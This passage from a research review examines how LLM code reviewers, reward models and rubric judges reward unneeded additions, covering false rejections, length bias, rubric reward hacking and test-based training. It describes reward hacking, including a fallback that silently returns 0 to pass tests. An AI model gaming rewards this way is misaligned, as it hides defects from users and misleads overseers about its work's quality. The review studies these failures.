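GPT-5.1 caught 94% of the planted wrong words and restored 64% of the missing ones. But it also suggested removals on 64% of the correct keys and additions on 54%. Subtracting these false alarms gives corrected detection rates of 0.30 for wrong words and 0.09 for missing ones. An earlier run of the same test gave 0.28 and 0.04. The correction is harsh because a detection had to name one of the planted words, while any suggestion on a correct key counted as a false alarm. The model's true detection rates are probably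 higher than the corrected ones, but its suggestions were still a poor guide to whether anything was missing.

When the task was to list words with a given meaning, GPT-5.1 restored 57% of the missing words but suggested additions on 84% of the complete keys. Some of those suggestions may have been good, since the dictionary behind the keys leaves out some synonyms. Older open models showed a similar trade-off. Qwen2.5-72B restored 37.5% of missing words and suggested 5.5 needless additions per complete key, while the 14B version restored 14.8% and suggested 1.2.

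Reasoning might help a reviewer that can apply a rule to one word at a time. Letting GPT-5.1 reason before writing the keys raised its F1 from 0.67 to 0.98, but Chen and colleagues did not report the same comparison for reviewing.

### Faults reported in correct code

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models short Python functions with descriptions of what each function should do. Each of more than 700 tasks came with a correct function and a buggy one. The models could not run the code. One prompt asked only whether the function met the description, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a fix.

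The table gives the share of correct functions that each model rejected on HumanEval, one of the three problem sets.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

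On all three problem sets, every model rejected more correct code when the prompt asked for a fix than when it asked only for a verdict. With the longer prompts, the models often caught a few more bugs but also wrongly rejected much more code. On the MBPP problem set, the longest prompt reduced the number of buggy functions GPT-4o accepted from 19 to almost none, but increased the number of correct functions it rejected from 184 to 451.

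Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections by their main complaint:

| Complaint about correct code | Share |
|---|---|
| Faulty logic or missing steps | 48.2% |
| Violates a requirement that the description does not contain | 14.1% |
| Wrong boundary, such as `<` instead of `≤` | 13.2% |
| Based on a misreading of the description | 11.7% |
| Everything else | 12.8% |

The last row includes unspecified edge cases, assumed input types and speculation about crashes, such as what happens if a value is `None`. An extra check would address these complaints most directly, but they make up less than an eighth of the total. Extra code might also satisfy some of the invented requirements and some complaints about missing steps, but it would not help with a mistaken claim that a boundary is wrong.

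Some rejections may have been reasonable, because a short description can allow more than one behavior. To check which rejections were valid, Jin and Chen ran both the original function and the model's proposed fix on the benchmark's tests and on further tests written by GPT-4o. They overturned a rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved the same way or broke something. This reduced GPT-4o's false rejections on MBPP from 88.7% to 40.0% and let through only 0.4% of the buggy functions. The method depends on good tests, which many reviewers lack.

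### Missing logic and excess logic

Some of Jin and Chen's buggy functions have missing logic, such as an absent check, and some have excess logic, which is extra code that makes the result wrong. When a model correctly rejected a buggy function, GPT-4o compared the model's explanation with the known type of bug.

When logic was missing, 81% of the explanations named the right type of error and 17% named a wrong one. When there was excess logic, 55% named a wrong type. The models nearly always described the symptom correctly, usually saying that the function would return the wrong result, but they were much less reliable about the cause, especially when it was excess logic.

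These figures cover only bugs that the models had already caught, so they are not detection rates. They could also reflect a general habit of describing faults as missing logic, which would often be correct when logic really was missing. In one of Jin and Chen's examples, a loop that counts digits stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0. The fix is to change one value, but the model said that part of the counting logic was missing. The match rates don't show how often this happened, because they don't separate wrong explanations by the type of fault given.

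If the habit is common, it could mislead an agent that revises its code in response to reviews. An agent whose code fails because of an extra line would be told that something was missing, and might add more code instead of deleting the line. Jin and Chen did not test how agents respond to the explanations.

The excess logic in this experiment also made the function fail, so the models had a visible error to explain. A harmless extra check causes no error, so a model reviewing it lacks even this weak clue.

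### What GPT-4 Turbo asked for

*Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) compared human reviewers with GPT-4 Turbo, a model released in 2023, on 179 merged pull requests. The human reviewers had requested 447 specific improvements. The model, asked to list any issues or answer "none", recommended about 2.4 times as many changes but matched only 10% of the human requests, or 23% counting partial matches.

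The table shows the most common types of comment that only the model made, by the share of pull requests in which they appeared.

| Type of comment | Share of pull requests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs, robustness and error handling | 70% | Make sure database cleanup runs even if a test fails |
| Documentation | 38% | Put the unit of time in the comment for the right field |
| Performance, memory and parallel execution | 36% | Make sure cache updates are safe when several run at once |
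| Duplicated, outdated or unneeded code | 34% | Use one of two similar imports consistently |
| Tests | 26% | Verify that the code calls the simulated objects as expected |
| Logging and messages | 23% | Log more detail when an error occurs |

Many of these comments are requests for more code or text, and the most common type is about the kind of precaution a defensive agent adds. But the model also flagged unneeded code in a third of the pull requests, so not all of its feedback would make patches longer.

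Crupi and colleagues judged a sample of 269 unmatched comments and found 43% meaningful and 25% not meaningful. The other 32% were generic: 44 asked whether further changes were needed, 34 asked the developer to double-check the change, and 8 only summarized it. An agent asked whether further changes are needed could add almost anything in response.

GPT-4 Turbo was poor at recognizing specific pieces of unneeded code. In 42 comments, human reviewers asked developers to remove such code. In one pull request to Jenkins, a tool for building software automatically, a developer had added a check that a user ID was neither null nor blank. The next line still replaced a null user ID with a default value, although the ID could no longer be null at that point. The human reviewer asked the developer to remove that line, but the model missed the problem even though it had both lines. In another case,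 a null check was unneeded because another function already made it, but the model had not been given that function. But a lack of context does not explain most of the misses, since giving the model more of the changed files lowered its share of matches.

GPT-4 Turbo also wrongly reported additions. It called two log messages superfluous because they might both appear, although the program could never write both. In another pull request, it wrongly suggested that a developer's annotation was redundant because an inner function already had the same one.

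### Current reviewers reject less correct code

*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models in November 2026. Each model, at three levels of reasoning effort, reviewed 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All the patches passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but stricter tests and a later check of the labels classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. The reviewers could read the whole repository and run code, and their instructions allowed them to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered.

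| Model | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 6% | 45–67% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 6–9% | 49–65% |
| Haiku 5.5 | 6–20% | 51–78% |

The ranges cover the three effort levels. These false alarm rates are far below those that Jin and Chen found for older models. Newer models, the ability to run code and the stricter grounds for rejection could all have contributed, but comparing the two experiments can't separate their effects.

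The false alarms were also better founded. Of 27 rejections of correct patches, 24 described a real defect, but in 18 of these the project's official fix had the same defect, and in 5 the defect lay outside the reported issue. Of the other three rejections, one described a defect that did not occur and two were impossible to verify. Fifteen of the 27 rejections were for not doing more than the issue required. An agent could avoid such rejections by fixing related problems that nobody had reported, and most of the needless edits on FixedBench were fixes of this kind.

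The high acceptance rates for wrong patches are harder to interpret because the stricter tests may check for behavior that the issues didn't require. A model compared the tests with the issues and classified the tested behavior as clearly required for only 6 of the 55 wrong patches and not required for 32.

The reviewers also identified many of the defects in patches they accepted. In 111 of 290 such reviews, the feedback named the defect that made the patch wrong, and in another 64 it named part of the defect. If a developer trains an agent only on whether the reviewer accepts the patch, the agent gets no penalty for these defects, just as if the reviewer had missed them.

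### Whether visible precautions would lower the penalty

The two sets of findings are consistent if a judge's complaints about omissions depend little on what is missing. Such a judge might overlook the blank phone number in one patch and ask for unnecessary error handling in another. An agent could then avoid complaints by adding visible precautions while still leaving out what the task needed.

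Fox and colleagues measured the first part of this explanation in clinical notes, using a judge that gave a single yes-or-no verdict. When they told the judge to look for omissions as well as unsupported statements, the share it flagged rose from 9.6% to 40.3% among notes with an omission, but also from 8.9% to 31.8% among clean notes. GPT-5.1 showed the same pattern when it reviewed word lists, often adding to keys that were already complete.

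For code, Jin and Chen measured invented faults, and Crupi and colleagues measured generic requests and requests from people that the model missed. Neither team removed a necessary check from a sound patch to see both whether the reviewer noticed and what else it requested. Jin and Chen's results suggest that models can recognize many omissions in a short function when its description is next to it. With the verdict-only prompt, GPT-4o rejected about 98% of the buggy HumanEval functions and 26% of the correct ones. Missing logic was only one of several types of bug in that set, but these results are much better than the near-chance results on clinical notes.

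The last step, that extra precautions lower an agent's penalty, is an inference. Let `f₀` be the chance that a judge wrongly demands a precaution when an unneeded check is absent, and `f₁` the chance when the check is present. With the earlier symbols for penalties and detection rates, adding the useless check pays off if

```
(f₀ − f₁) c_m > d_a c_a
```

The earlier calculation with false alarms assumed that adding the check always prevents the complaint, which makes `f₁` zero. The new studies allow only rough estimates of `f₀`. GPT-4o rejected 73% of correct HumanEval functions when asked for a fix. If 14% of those rejections cited an invented requirement, as in Jin and Chen's full sample, GPT-4o would have rejected about 10% of correct functions that way. In 15 of 315 reviews of correct patches, or about 5%, the Claude 5.5 reviewers rejected the patch and demanded more than the issue required.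 The chance that a reviewer demands any particular check must be lower, since these figures cover every kind of extra demand.

None of the studies measured `f₁`, and it may not be much lower than `f₀`. Crupi and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 Turbo made very general comments in almost every review. If a judge asks for better error handling whatever the patch contains, adding it doesn't help the agent. More code also gives the judge more to criticize. But judges often prefer longer answers, which could raise the score of a padded patch even if the number of complaints stayed the same.

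The detection rate for unneeded additions, `d_a`, is also unknown for model reviewers, because the text inserted in these experiments was out of place, false or against a stated rule, and an unneeded check is usually none of these. Researchers could measure the missing quantities by adding a useless check to half of a set of correct patches and having the same judge review them all. The difference in demands for precautions between the two halves would give `f₀ − f₁`. The rate of objections to the added check, minus false alarms, would give `d_a`. The difference in average score would show directly whether padding raises scores.

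## Preference ratings, reward models and rubrics

Developers must turn reviewers' opinions into numbers before using them to train a model. Those who cannot rely on tests commonly do this in one of two ways. They collect people's choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them, or they write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and have a judge model mark which ones an answer meets. Both methods can reward additions that nobody asked for.

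### From choices to a reward

Each item in a preference dataset contains a prompt, two answers and a rater's choice between them. The usual way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which Oprea and Bâra (2026) set out in *Preference learning in shades of gray*. If a reward model gives answer A the score `r_A` and answer B the score `r_B`, the predicted probability that a rater prefers A is

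```
P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))
```

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises the chance to 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of `−log P` over the chosen answers. The calculation doesn't include the raters' reasons for their choices.

Suppose raters compare many pairs of equally good answers in which one answer is 100 words longer, and they choose the longer one 55% of the time. The best-fitting gap in scores is `ln(0.55/0.45)`, or about 0.2. If the reward model extrapolates linearly, 500 extra words add about one point to the score, and the model predicts that 73% of raters would prefer the longer answer, even though no rater has seen a pair that differs by that much.

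Reinforcement learning then exaggerates the preference. If the model writes the longer version for a share `q` of prompts, its average reward rises by `0.2q`, which is highest when `q` is 1. A model that maximizes the reward therefore always writes the longer version, whereas one that imitated the raters would write it 55% of the time.

Developers usually penalize a model during training for drifting from the original model. If the longer version earns 0.2 more reward and the penalty has weight `β`, the best policy multiplies the original odds of the longer version by `e^(0.2/β)`. With a weight of 0.1, even odds become about 7 to 1. With a weight of 0.01, the longer version becomes almost certain, although training may stop well before then. Some algorithms also divide the differences in reward among answers to the same prompt by their spread. When the answers differ only in length, a gap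 of 0.2 then has as much influence as a gap of 2.

Singhal and colleagues (2023) gave early evidence of this in practice. They found that reward improved largely because answers got longer, and they traced the problem to the reward models, according to Kadam (2026) in *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review of 628 studies on improving model-written code. Kadam names this as one of two training mechanisms that could make code verbose. The other is a bias in a popular reinforcement learning algorithm that lengthens answers, especially wrong ones. Kadam notes that neither mechanism "was studied on code quality directly".

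The raters' preference for length can be hard to see in the data. Oprea and Bâra measured answers in HH-RLHF, a set of about 169,000 comparisons released by Anthropic, and found that the chosen texts averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940.

### Ratings of code answers

The preference for longer answers is stronger in ratings of code. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 comparisons of answers from 17 models, including 8,857 about code. At least three people judged each pair and briefly explained their choice, and the raters for code had worked in software engineering. Including any explanation around the code, the preferred code answers averaged 2,285 characters and the others 1,914.

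Wang and colleagues also trained a separate reward model on each group of ratings. They tested these models on RM-Bench, a benchmark of correct and incorrect answers to questions about chat, math, code and safety. In its easy version, the correct answer is longer or has more formatting, such as headings and lists, while in its hard version the incorrect answer is the longer or more formatted one.

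| Ratings used for training | Extra length of preferred answers | Reward model picks the correct answer when it is the more elaborate one | Reward model picks the correct answer when the wrong one is more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 19.4% | 94.0% | 52.2% |
| Science and engineering | 10.6% | 90.6% | 70.1% |
| General | 8.7% | 90.4% | 67.5% |
| Languages other than English | 3.6% | 86.5% | 80.0% |

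The reward model trained on code ratings did little better than chance at scoring a plain correct answer above an elaborate wrong one. The group with the largest difference in length produced the reward model most influenced by elaboration, but the groups also differ in size, subject and raters, so length may not be the whole cause.

Wang and colleagues then trained Llama 3.3 70B with two reward models, one built from the combined ratings of the three English groups and the other from the multilingual ratings. The English reward model made answers 3.4 to 3.8 times as long on three benchmarks, while the multilingual one changed their length by less than 5%. The two runs used different prompts, learning rates and numbers of steps, so the comparison isn't clean. Still, raters who preferred answers 9 to 19% longer helped produce a model whose answers were more than three times their original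 length, an exaggeration that the arithmetic predicts.

In one example, a user asks for a folk tune in a text notation for music. The model trained with the English ratings wrote the tune, but also explained the notation, justified its choices, recommended software and gave tips on composing. Wang and colleagues suggest that beginners may welcome this and that other readers can skip it. Unrequested code is harder to skip, because it runs whether or not anyone reads it. On one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo rated the longer answers 9.24 and the original model's 8.29, but a judge that favors long answers would share the reward model's bias.

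Word counts from the raters' explanations don't show whether missing or unneeded material decided more choices. In the code group, 55% of explanations contained a word about correctness or completeness, such as "wrong" or "missing", and 54% contained one about clarity or relevance, such as "clear" or "unnecessary". Length or detail came up in 38%, but this count includes both "concise" and "comprehensive". The explanations are public, so a researcher could sort them by the fault they describe.

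The rating instructions treated omissions and additions differently. Wang and colleagues asked raters to put overall helpfulness first, correctness and completeness second, and clarity third. Missing information counted against completeness, while irrelevant or repeated information counted against clarity. An answer that lacked a required detail would therefore usually lose to one with an irrelevant section, which is often the right decision. Raters also had to check that code had enough comments.

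Other instructions discouraged padding. The highest helpfulness rating required an answer without unnecessary information, and raters were told to slightly prefer the shorter of two tied answers. Raters still preferred longer code answers, but many of those answers may have been better. The HelpSteer3 raters were comparing answers that could differ in whether they solved the problem, whereas Zhu and colleagues' annotators compared two repairs that both worked and nearly always found the smaller one easier to review.

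HelpSteer3-Preference can't settle how raters weigh a missing check against an unneeded one, because its pairs come from different models answering chat questions and nobody constructed them to differ in a single check. Arenas, where people vote between two generated programs, have a similar problem if voters only run the programs, because a check that never triggers has no visible effect.

Records of what developers do with an agent's patch could be more informative. If a developer deletes a check the agent added, or later writes one it left out, the edit shows which kind of error they were correcting. A full revert gives much less information about the reason. If the developer never notices an unnecessary check, the patch is recorded as accepted, and a reward model trained on acceptances would treat the check as part of a good answer.

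### Separating length from completeness

A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, so a preference for length isn't necessarily a bias. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) tested five judge models from 2024 and 2025 on two kinds of answer pairs, to separate a preference for content from a preference for length. For 50 expansion pairs, a model elaborated a short answer without adding facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. For 25 truncation pairs, Soumik cut a complete answer to about 40% of its length. A model that judges by content should call the expansion pairs ties and choose the complete answer in the truncation pairs.

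The first two columns of figures show the share of expansion pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer, minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one.

| Judge | Preference for length, simple prompt | Preference for length, detailed prompt | Complete answer chosen over truncated, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
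| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.14 | 100% |

Three of the judges favored elaboration that added no facts. The negative scores for GPT-4o and Claude amount to only two and six pairs, so they could be due to chance. The detailed prompt asked the judge to reason step by step and score the answers on several criteria, and Soumik ran it twice with the answers in opposite orders. The detailed prompt raised the preference for length in four of the five judges, possibly because its criteria included completeness and depth of reasoning, which elaboration can seem to improve, but did not include brevity.

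In 16 of the 50 expansion pairs, the supposedly expanded answer came out shorter. Soumik scored those pairs by actual length. The truncation results are less reassuring than they look, because it is much easier for a judge that sees both versions to notice that more than half of an answer is gone than to notice one missing line in a patch.

Reward models are less consistent. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on correct and incorrect solutions to school math problems. Each correct solution had a concise version of about 171 words and a verbose version of about 477, while the incorrect solutions averaged 184. A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution equally often whether it is concise or verbose.

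All five reward models showed some bias, but in different directions. The oldest scored correct solutions higher mainly when they were verbose. Several newer ones penalized verbosity so much that they sometimes scored a concise wrong solution higher than a verbose correct one. Their developers had chosen training data to remove the bias toward length, and Fein and colleagues think this overcorrected. An agent trained with such a reward model might leave out needed checks, so correcting length bias can replace one penalty asymmetry with another.

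Fein and colleagues tried a correction that doesn't require retraining. They recorded the numbers a reward model computes internally while reading verbose and concise correct solutions. They used the average difference between the two sets as a direction associated with verbosity, and removed that direction before the model computed its score. This narrowed the gap on the math problems. In the oldest model, the rank correlation between length and reward on a separate benchmark fell from 0.61 to 0.07.

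The correction slightly lowered average accuracy on RewardBench2, which tests whether reward models rank better answers higher, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model chose the best of 64 solutions to new math problems, the correction slightly raised average accuracy, from 62.1% to 62.8%. Fein and colleagues did not train a language model with the corrected rewards, so the effect on what a model learns to write is unknown. Using a single direction to correct for verbosity might also remove credit for useful detail in answers that are harder to check than school math.

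Their results also show that reward models don't favor every kind of precaution. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", the models' accuracy at preferring it to a wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6%. A model trained on such rewards could learn to write longer answers while admitting less doubt.

### When every criterion asks for something

A rubric makes the grounds for a reward explicit. Each criterion has a weight `w`, and a judge model gives it a mark `s` of 1 if it holds and 0 if it doesn't. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the usual formula, with the result limited to the range from 0 to 1:

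```
reward = (sum of w × s over all criteria) / (sum of the positive weights)
```

Criteria with negative weights describe things an answer should avoid.

Suppose an agent has to build a customer form for the online shop, and the rubric has ten criteria of weight 1, each beginning with "includes", such as "includes handling for a blank phone number". The agent can't see the rubric. Its patch meets seven criteria and earns 0.7. Adding an unnecessary check for a missing customer leaves the reward at 0.7, and adding something with a 2% chance of matching one of the three remaining criteria raises the expected reward by 0.002. With no penalty for additions, the threshold from the earlier formula is zero.

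An eleventh criterion with a weight of −1, "contains checks that can never fail", would lower the reward to 0.6 if the judge noticed the spare check. If the judge notices every spare check, a first doubtful check is worth adding only if it has more than a 50% chance of matching a criterion. If the judge notices one in ten, the threshold is 9%.

This protection is limited because the judge marks only yes or no. Once one spare check has triggered the deduction, nine more add no further deduction, and the threshold returns to zero. The agent can also offset the 0.1 deduction by meeting one more criterion. Deducting for each spare check would fix the first problem but not the second.

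Some large public rubric sets have no negative weights. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and science questions with rubrics from the RubricHub collection. Their datasets contain about 36,000 prompts, and every criterion has a positive weight. Some of these rubrics may still discourage padding, because a positive criterion can reward an answer for avoiding something.

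HealthBench is a set of medical conversations with criteria for grading the answers, including a group of physician-written criteria for broader qualities. One is that an urgent referral should not be buried in a long reply. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports that evaluations of leading models now penalize longer answers on HealthBench.

### What models learn from rubrics

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested what a weighted sum encourages by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. It compared the weighted sum with two alternatives. The first sorted the same criteria into a few groups and gave a group credit only if the answer met all its criteria. The second, called ProRubric, also had a model rewrite each group as a single description ending in a failure clause, which names something that cancels the group's credit, such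 as delaying urgent care.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved each reward by about one point, so smaller changes mean little. The weighted sum therefore imposed almost no penalty for the needless test or for the most serious omission, the missing recommendation. The strongest incentive was to mention more items, because the model could gain more from small items than from getting the main decision right. This differs from a case where an agent pads its work because omissions are heavily penalized.

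Training raised a small model, Qwen3-4B, from a score of 26.6 to 32.1 on HealthBench's detailed criteria, but lowered it from 54.1 to 26.0 on the physicians' broader criteria. Its answers became four times as long. It replied to the message "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

Length alone doesn't explain the fall. Shortening the answers by 42% left the score on the physicians' criteria about the same, while grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered a third of the loss. The damage also depended on the subject. Two judges that saw no rubric preferred the untrained model's medical answers but the trained model's writing and general dialogue, and they disagreed about which model gave better science answers.

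Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar reversal but attribute it to rubrics that leave out important faults. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with a judge that agreed with a panel of three leading models on about 92% of criteria. Strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model had improved mainly on completeness and on criteria that require something to be present, but it had become worse on factual correctness, conciseness and relevance.

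*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* emphasizes the summing of scores, which lets points from easy criteria make up for a missed decision. The two explanations are compatible. Grouping the criteria stopped answers from earning points for naming items, but the needless test lowered the score only after the researchers added failure clauses, because none of the original criteria mentioned it.

A weak judge can also miss omissions, even when the rubric lists every needed item. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. Across all runs, about a third of these mistaken credits involved treating something absent or unstated as present. A model can therefore earn credit by writing about the right subject without making the required point.

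Some models trained on rubrics write less. *Autorubric* (2026) trained a version of Qwen3-4B on four-fifths of a set of 402 prompts with complex instructions and an average of seven criteria each. On the remaining 81 prompts, answers became 33% shorter, while the number with perfect scores rose from 21 to 30. The test is small, but it shows that rubrics don't always reward length. Complex instructions often limit what an answer may contain, so an extra paragraph can break a rule, which it usually can't in an open-ended medical answer.

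The effect of negative criteria on the trained model is less clear than their effect on the reward. Qwen3-4B scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria when trained with ProRubric, compared with 26.0 when trained with the weighted sum and 54.1 before training. ProRubric also gave a higher score than the weighted sum on the detailed criteria, at 35.0. Grouping alone had already recovered about nine points on the physicians' criteria, a third of the loss, which suggests that the failure clauses and rewriting added little to that score. They may matter more for the particular faults they name.

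*V-Rubrics* (2026), which describes rubrics for models that answer questions about images, uses a stricter rule. If the judge confirms that an answer contains a named pitfall, the answer loses its credit for the other criteria and for the final answer. Under this rule, a coding agent could not offset the penalty by adding more material. But false alarms would also do more harm. An agent that included a necessary null check would lose all its credit if the judge mistook the check for a useless one, and it might learn to leave such checks out.

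## What agents learn from rewards based on tests

Developers of coding agents can avoid the biases of raters and judge models by basing the reward on tests. Tests don't favor long answers, but as in the phone number example, they also don't penalize an unneeded check, however much trouble it causes later.

### When unneeded code costs nothing

When an unneeded check breaks no test, its detection rate in the threshold formula is zero, so the threshold is also zero. The agent then gains by adding any check that might be needed and might be tested.

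Suppose a check has a 2% chance of being needed, and the tests have a 25% chance of covering the case it handles. Leaving it out lowers the agent's chance of passing by half a percentage point, and adding it carries no penalty. An agent that adds ten such checks will pass about five percentage points more often than one that adds none, although on average 9.8 of the ten are useless.

When no test covers the case, leaving the check out costs nothing either. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks*, prove that a test-based reward then gives training nothing to work with. Write `π(a)` for the probability that the model takes action `a`, `∇π(a)` for how that probability changes when training adjusts the model, and `R` for the expected reward, which here is the same for every action. The training signal at that point is

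```
Σ ∇π(a) × R = R × Σ ∇π(a) = 0
```

The second sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1, so one action can only become more likely if others become less likely. A test-based reward therefore cannot directly remove a habit of over-checking where the extra checks don't change the test results. It might still spread the habit, because the same model writes all the code. If the model is rewarded for adding checks where tests cover them, it may also start adding them where tests don't.

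Luo and colleagues studied extra checking during a task, such as rerunning a test that has just passed, rather than extra code in the patch. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, passed 97.8% of its runs with extra checking and 96.5% of the others. When the instructions didn't specify how much to check, four frontier models checked more than necessary in 64% to 98% of runs, and passed at least 98.8% of those runs. Runs with extra checking typically took about one and a half times as long as the same model's other runs, but the tests didn't measure time. These results fit the proof, though they don't show where the frontier models learned to check more than necessary.

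### A default value that hides a crash

Tests can also actively reward unneeded code. Suppose the online shop wants to show customers their loyalty points. The database column is called `loyalty_points`, but the agent guesses `points`:

```python
def points_balance(customer_id):
    row = load_customer(customer_id)
    return row["points"]
```

Python raises an error because the column doesn't exist, and the test fails. A second attempt makes the same mistake inside a `try` block, followed by an `except` block that runs if anything goes wrong:

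```python
def points_balance(customer_id):
    try:
        row = load_customer(customer_id)
        return row["points"]
    except Exception:
        return 0
```

If the test uses a newly created customer and expects a balance of 0, this version passes. In the shop, it will show every customer a balance of 0, even those with thousands of points, and there will be no error message.

Suppose the agent gets the column name wrong in 10% of its attempts, and a quarter of the time the tests use only new customers. The agent passes 90% of the time without the fallback and 92.5% with it. All of the gain comes from broken code. When the column name is right, the `except` block normally never runs, so it doesn't lower the pass rate.

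Better tests would remove the gain. If a test used a customer with 250 points, the second version would return 0 and fail. But the first version would fail too, so the fallback would still do no worse than the crash. For the fallback to lower the reward, a test has to require an error. For example, a test could look up the balance of a customer who doesn't exist and pass only if the function raises an error. Code with the right column name would then pass without the fallback and fail with it.

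The fallback can also backfire when an agent runs its code before submitting it. The crash would have shown the agent that the column name was wrong, and the agent could have corrected it. With the fallback, the agent sees a plausible 0 and may move on. Training is therefore likely to favor fallbacks most when the model submits code without running it, or when its trial runs are as easy to pass as the test with the new customer.

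### From test results to training

The clearest evidence on training with tests alone comes from Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*. They used group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task:

1. The model attempts the task several times, six in this case.
2. The tests run on each attempt, which earns 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
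3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how much the rewards vary. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. Training makes the text of attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the text of attempts with a negative advantage less likely.

If four of the six attempts pass, each passing attempt gets an advantage of about 0.71 and each failed attempt gets about −1.41. If all six pass, every advantage is zero, and the algorithm treats a one-line repair and a sixty-line rewrite alike. In one of Zhan and colleagues' training runs, all six attempts passed in 51% of groups and all six failed in 14%, so the test results differed within a group, and gave the agent something to learn from, in 35% of groups.

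In those mixed groups, training reinforces the whole text of a passing attempt, including lines that did not help it pass. Over many groups, this has no net effect on padding if padded and lean attempts pass equally often, but padding becomes more common if padded attempts pass slightly more often, as in the loyalty points example.

### Three models trained on tests alone

Zhan and colleagues trained models on 5,274 short Python programs with planted single-line bugs. Each prompt contained the buggy code, a description of the task, and an instruction to make minimal edits. The models never saw the tests.

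As the smallest model, Qwen3.5-4B, trained on these tasks, its average edit grew from 3.94 lines to 8.28. Edit size and pass rate rose and fell together at first, but later the pass rate leveled off while the edits kept growing. The researchers also gave the model 200 correct programs at intervals during training. It returned 30.8% of them unchanged at the start and 20.5% near the end.

After training, the researchers tested models of three sizes on 1,205 new buggy programs and 1,512 correct ones. Edit precision is the share of edited lines that the repair needed. Each cell gives the figure before and after training with rewards based only on tests.

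| Model | Buggy programs repaired | Edit precision | Lines edited | Correct programs left alone | Correct programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 36.5% → 55.1% | 35.8% → 30.0% | 15.3 → 13.8 | 30.6% → 19.3% | 19.3% → 17.8% |
| 9B | 41.2% → 63.9% | 43.9% → 41.7% | 13.7 → 11.9 | 36.6% → 30.7% | 18.7% → 11.4% |
| 27B | 72.9% → 76.3% | 49.8% → 43.2% | 7.4 → 7.9 | 31.1% → 26.9% | 15.5% → 12.6% |

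On new programs, edit precision fell at every model size, but the average number of edited lines fell at 4B and 9B and rose only slightly at 27B, so the growth in edits during training didn't consistently carry over. The untrained 4B model edited 15.3 lines per new program, about four times as many as on the training tasks, so the averages for the two sets aren't directly comparable.

Precision and the average number of edited lines can both fall if a few complete rewrites account for a large share of the edited lines. Training may have prevented some of those rewrites while adding a line or two to many ordinary repairs. Precision also fell even though fixing more bugs should have raised it, since a repair earns no precision for a bug it fails to fix.

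Still, the drops in precision are small. Another test-only run of the 4B model had a precision of 33.4%, 2.4 points below the untrained model. The 4B model in the table also lost 21 points on a benchmark for predicting the output of short programs, which suggests that training had damaged it more generally. The 9B model had no such loss, and its precision fell by 2.2 points.

The results on correct programs are more consistent. After training, all three models left fewer of them unchanged but also broke fewer, so more of their needless edits must have been harmless. The prompt partly caused these edits because it said that the code contained bugs even when it didn't. Zhan and colleagues therefore also tested a prompt that asked the models to check for a bug first and return the code unchanged if they found none. All the models left more correct programs unchanged with this prompt, but those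 trained on tests alone still left fewer unchanged than their untrained versions did, at 51% versus 68% for the 4B model, 52% versus 71% for the 9B model, and 68% versus 76% for the 27B model.

The choice of training tasks may explain this better than the lack of a penalty for extra edits. Every training program had a bug, so returning the code unchanged always earned zero, and a model could learn that there is always something to fix. Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that this was also why agents edited code that already contained the fix. Zhan and colleagues trained some models with correct programs mixed in, but they also rewarded smaller changes to those programs, so the results can't separate the two causes.

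### From planted bugs to frontier agents

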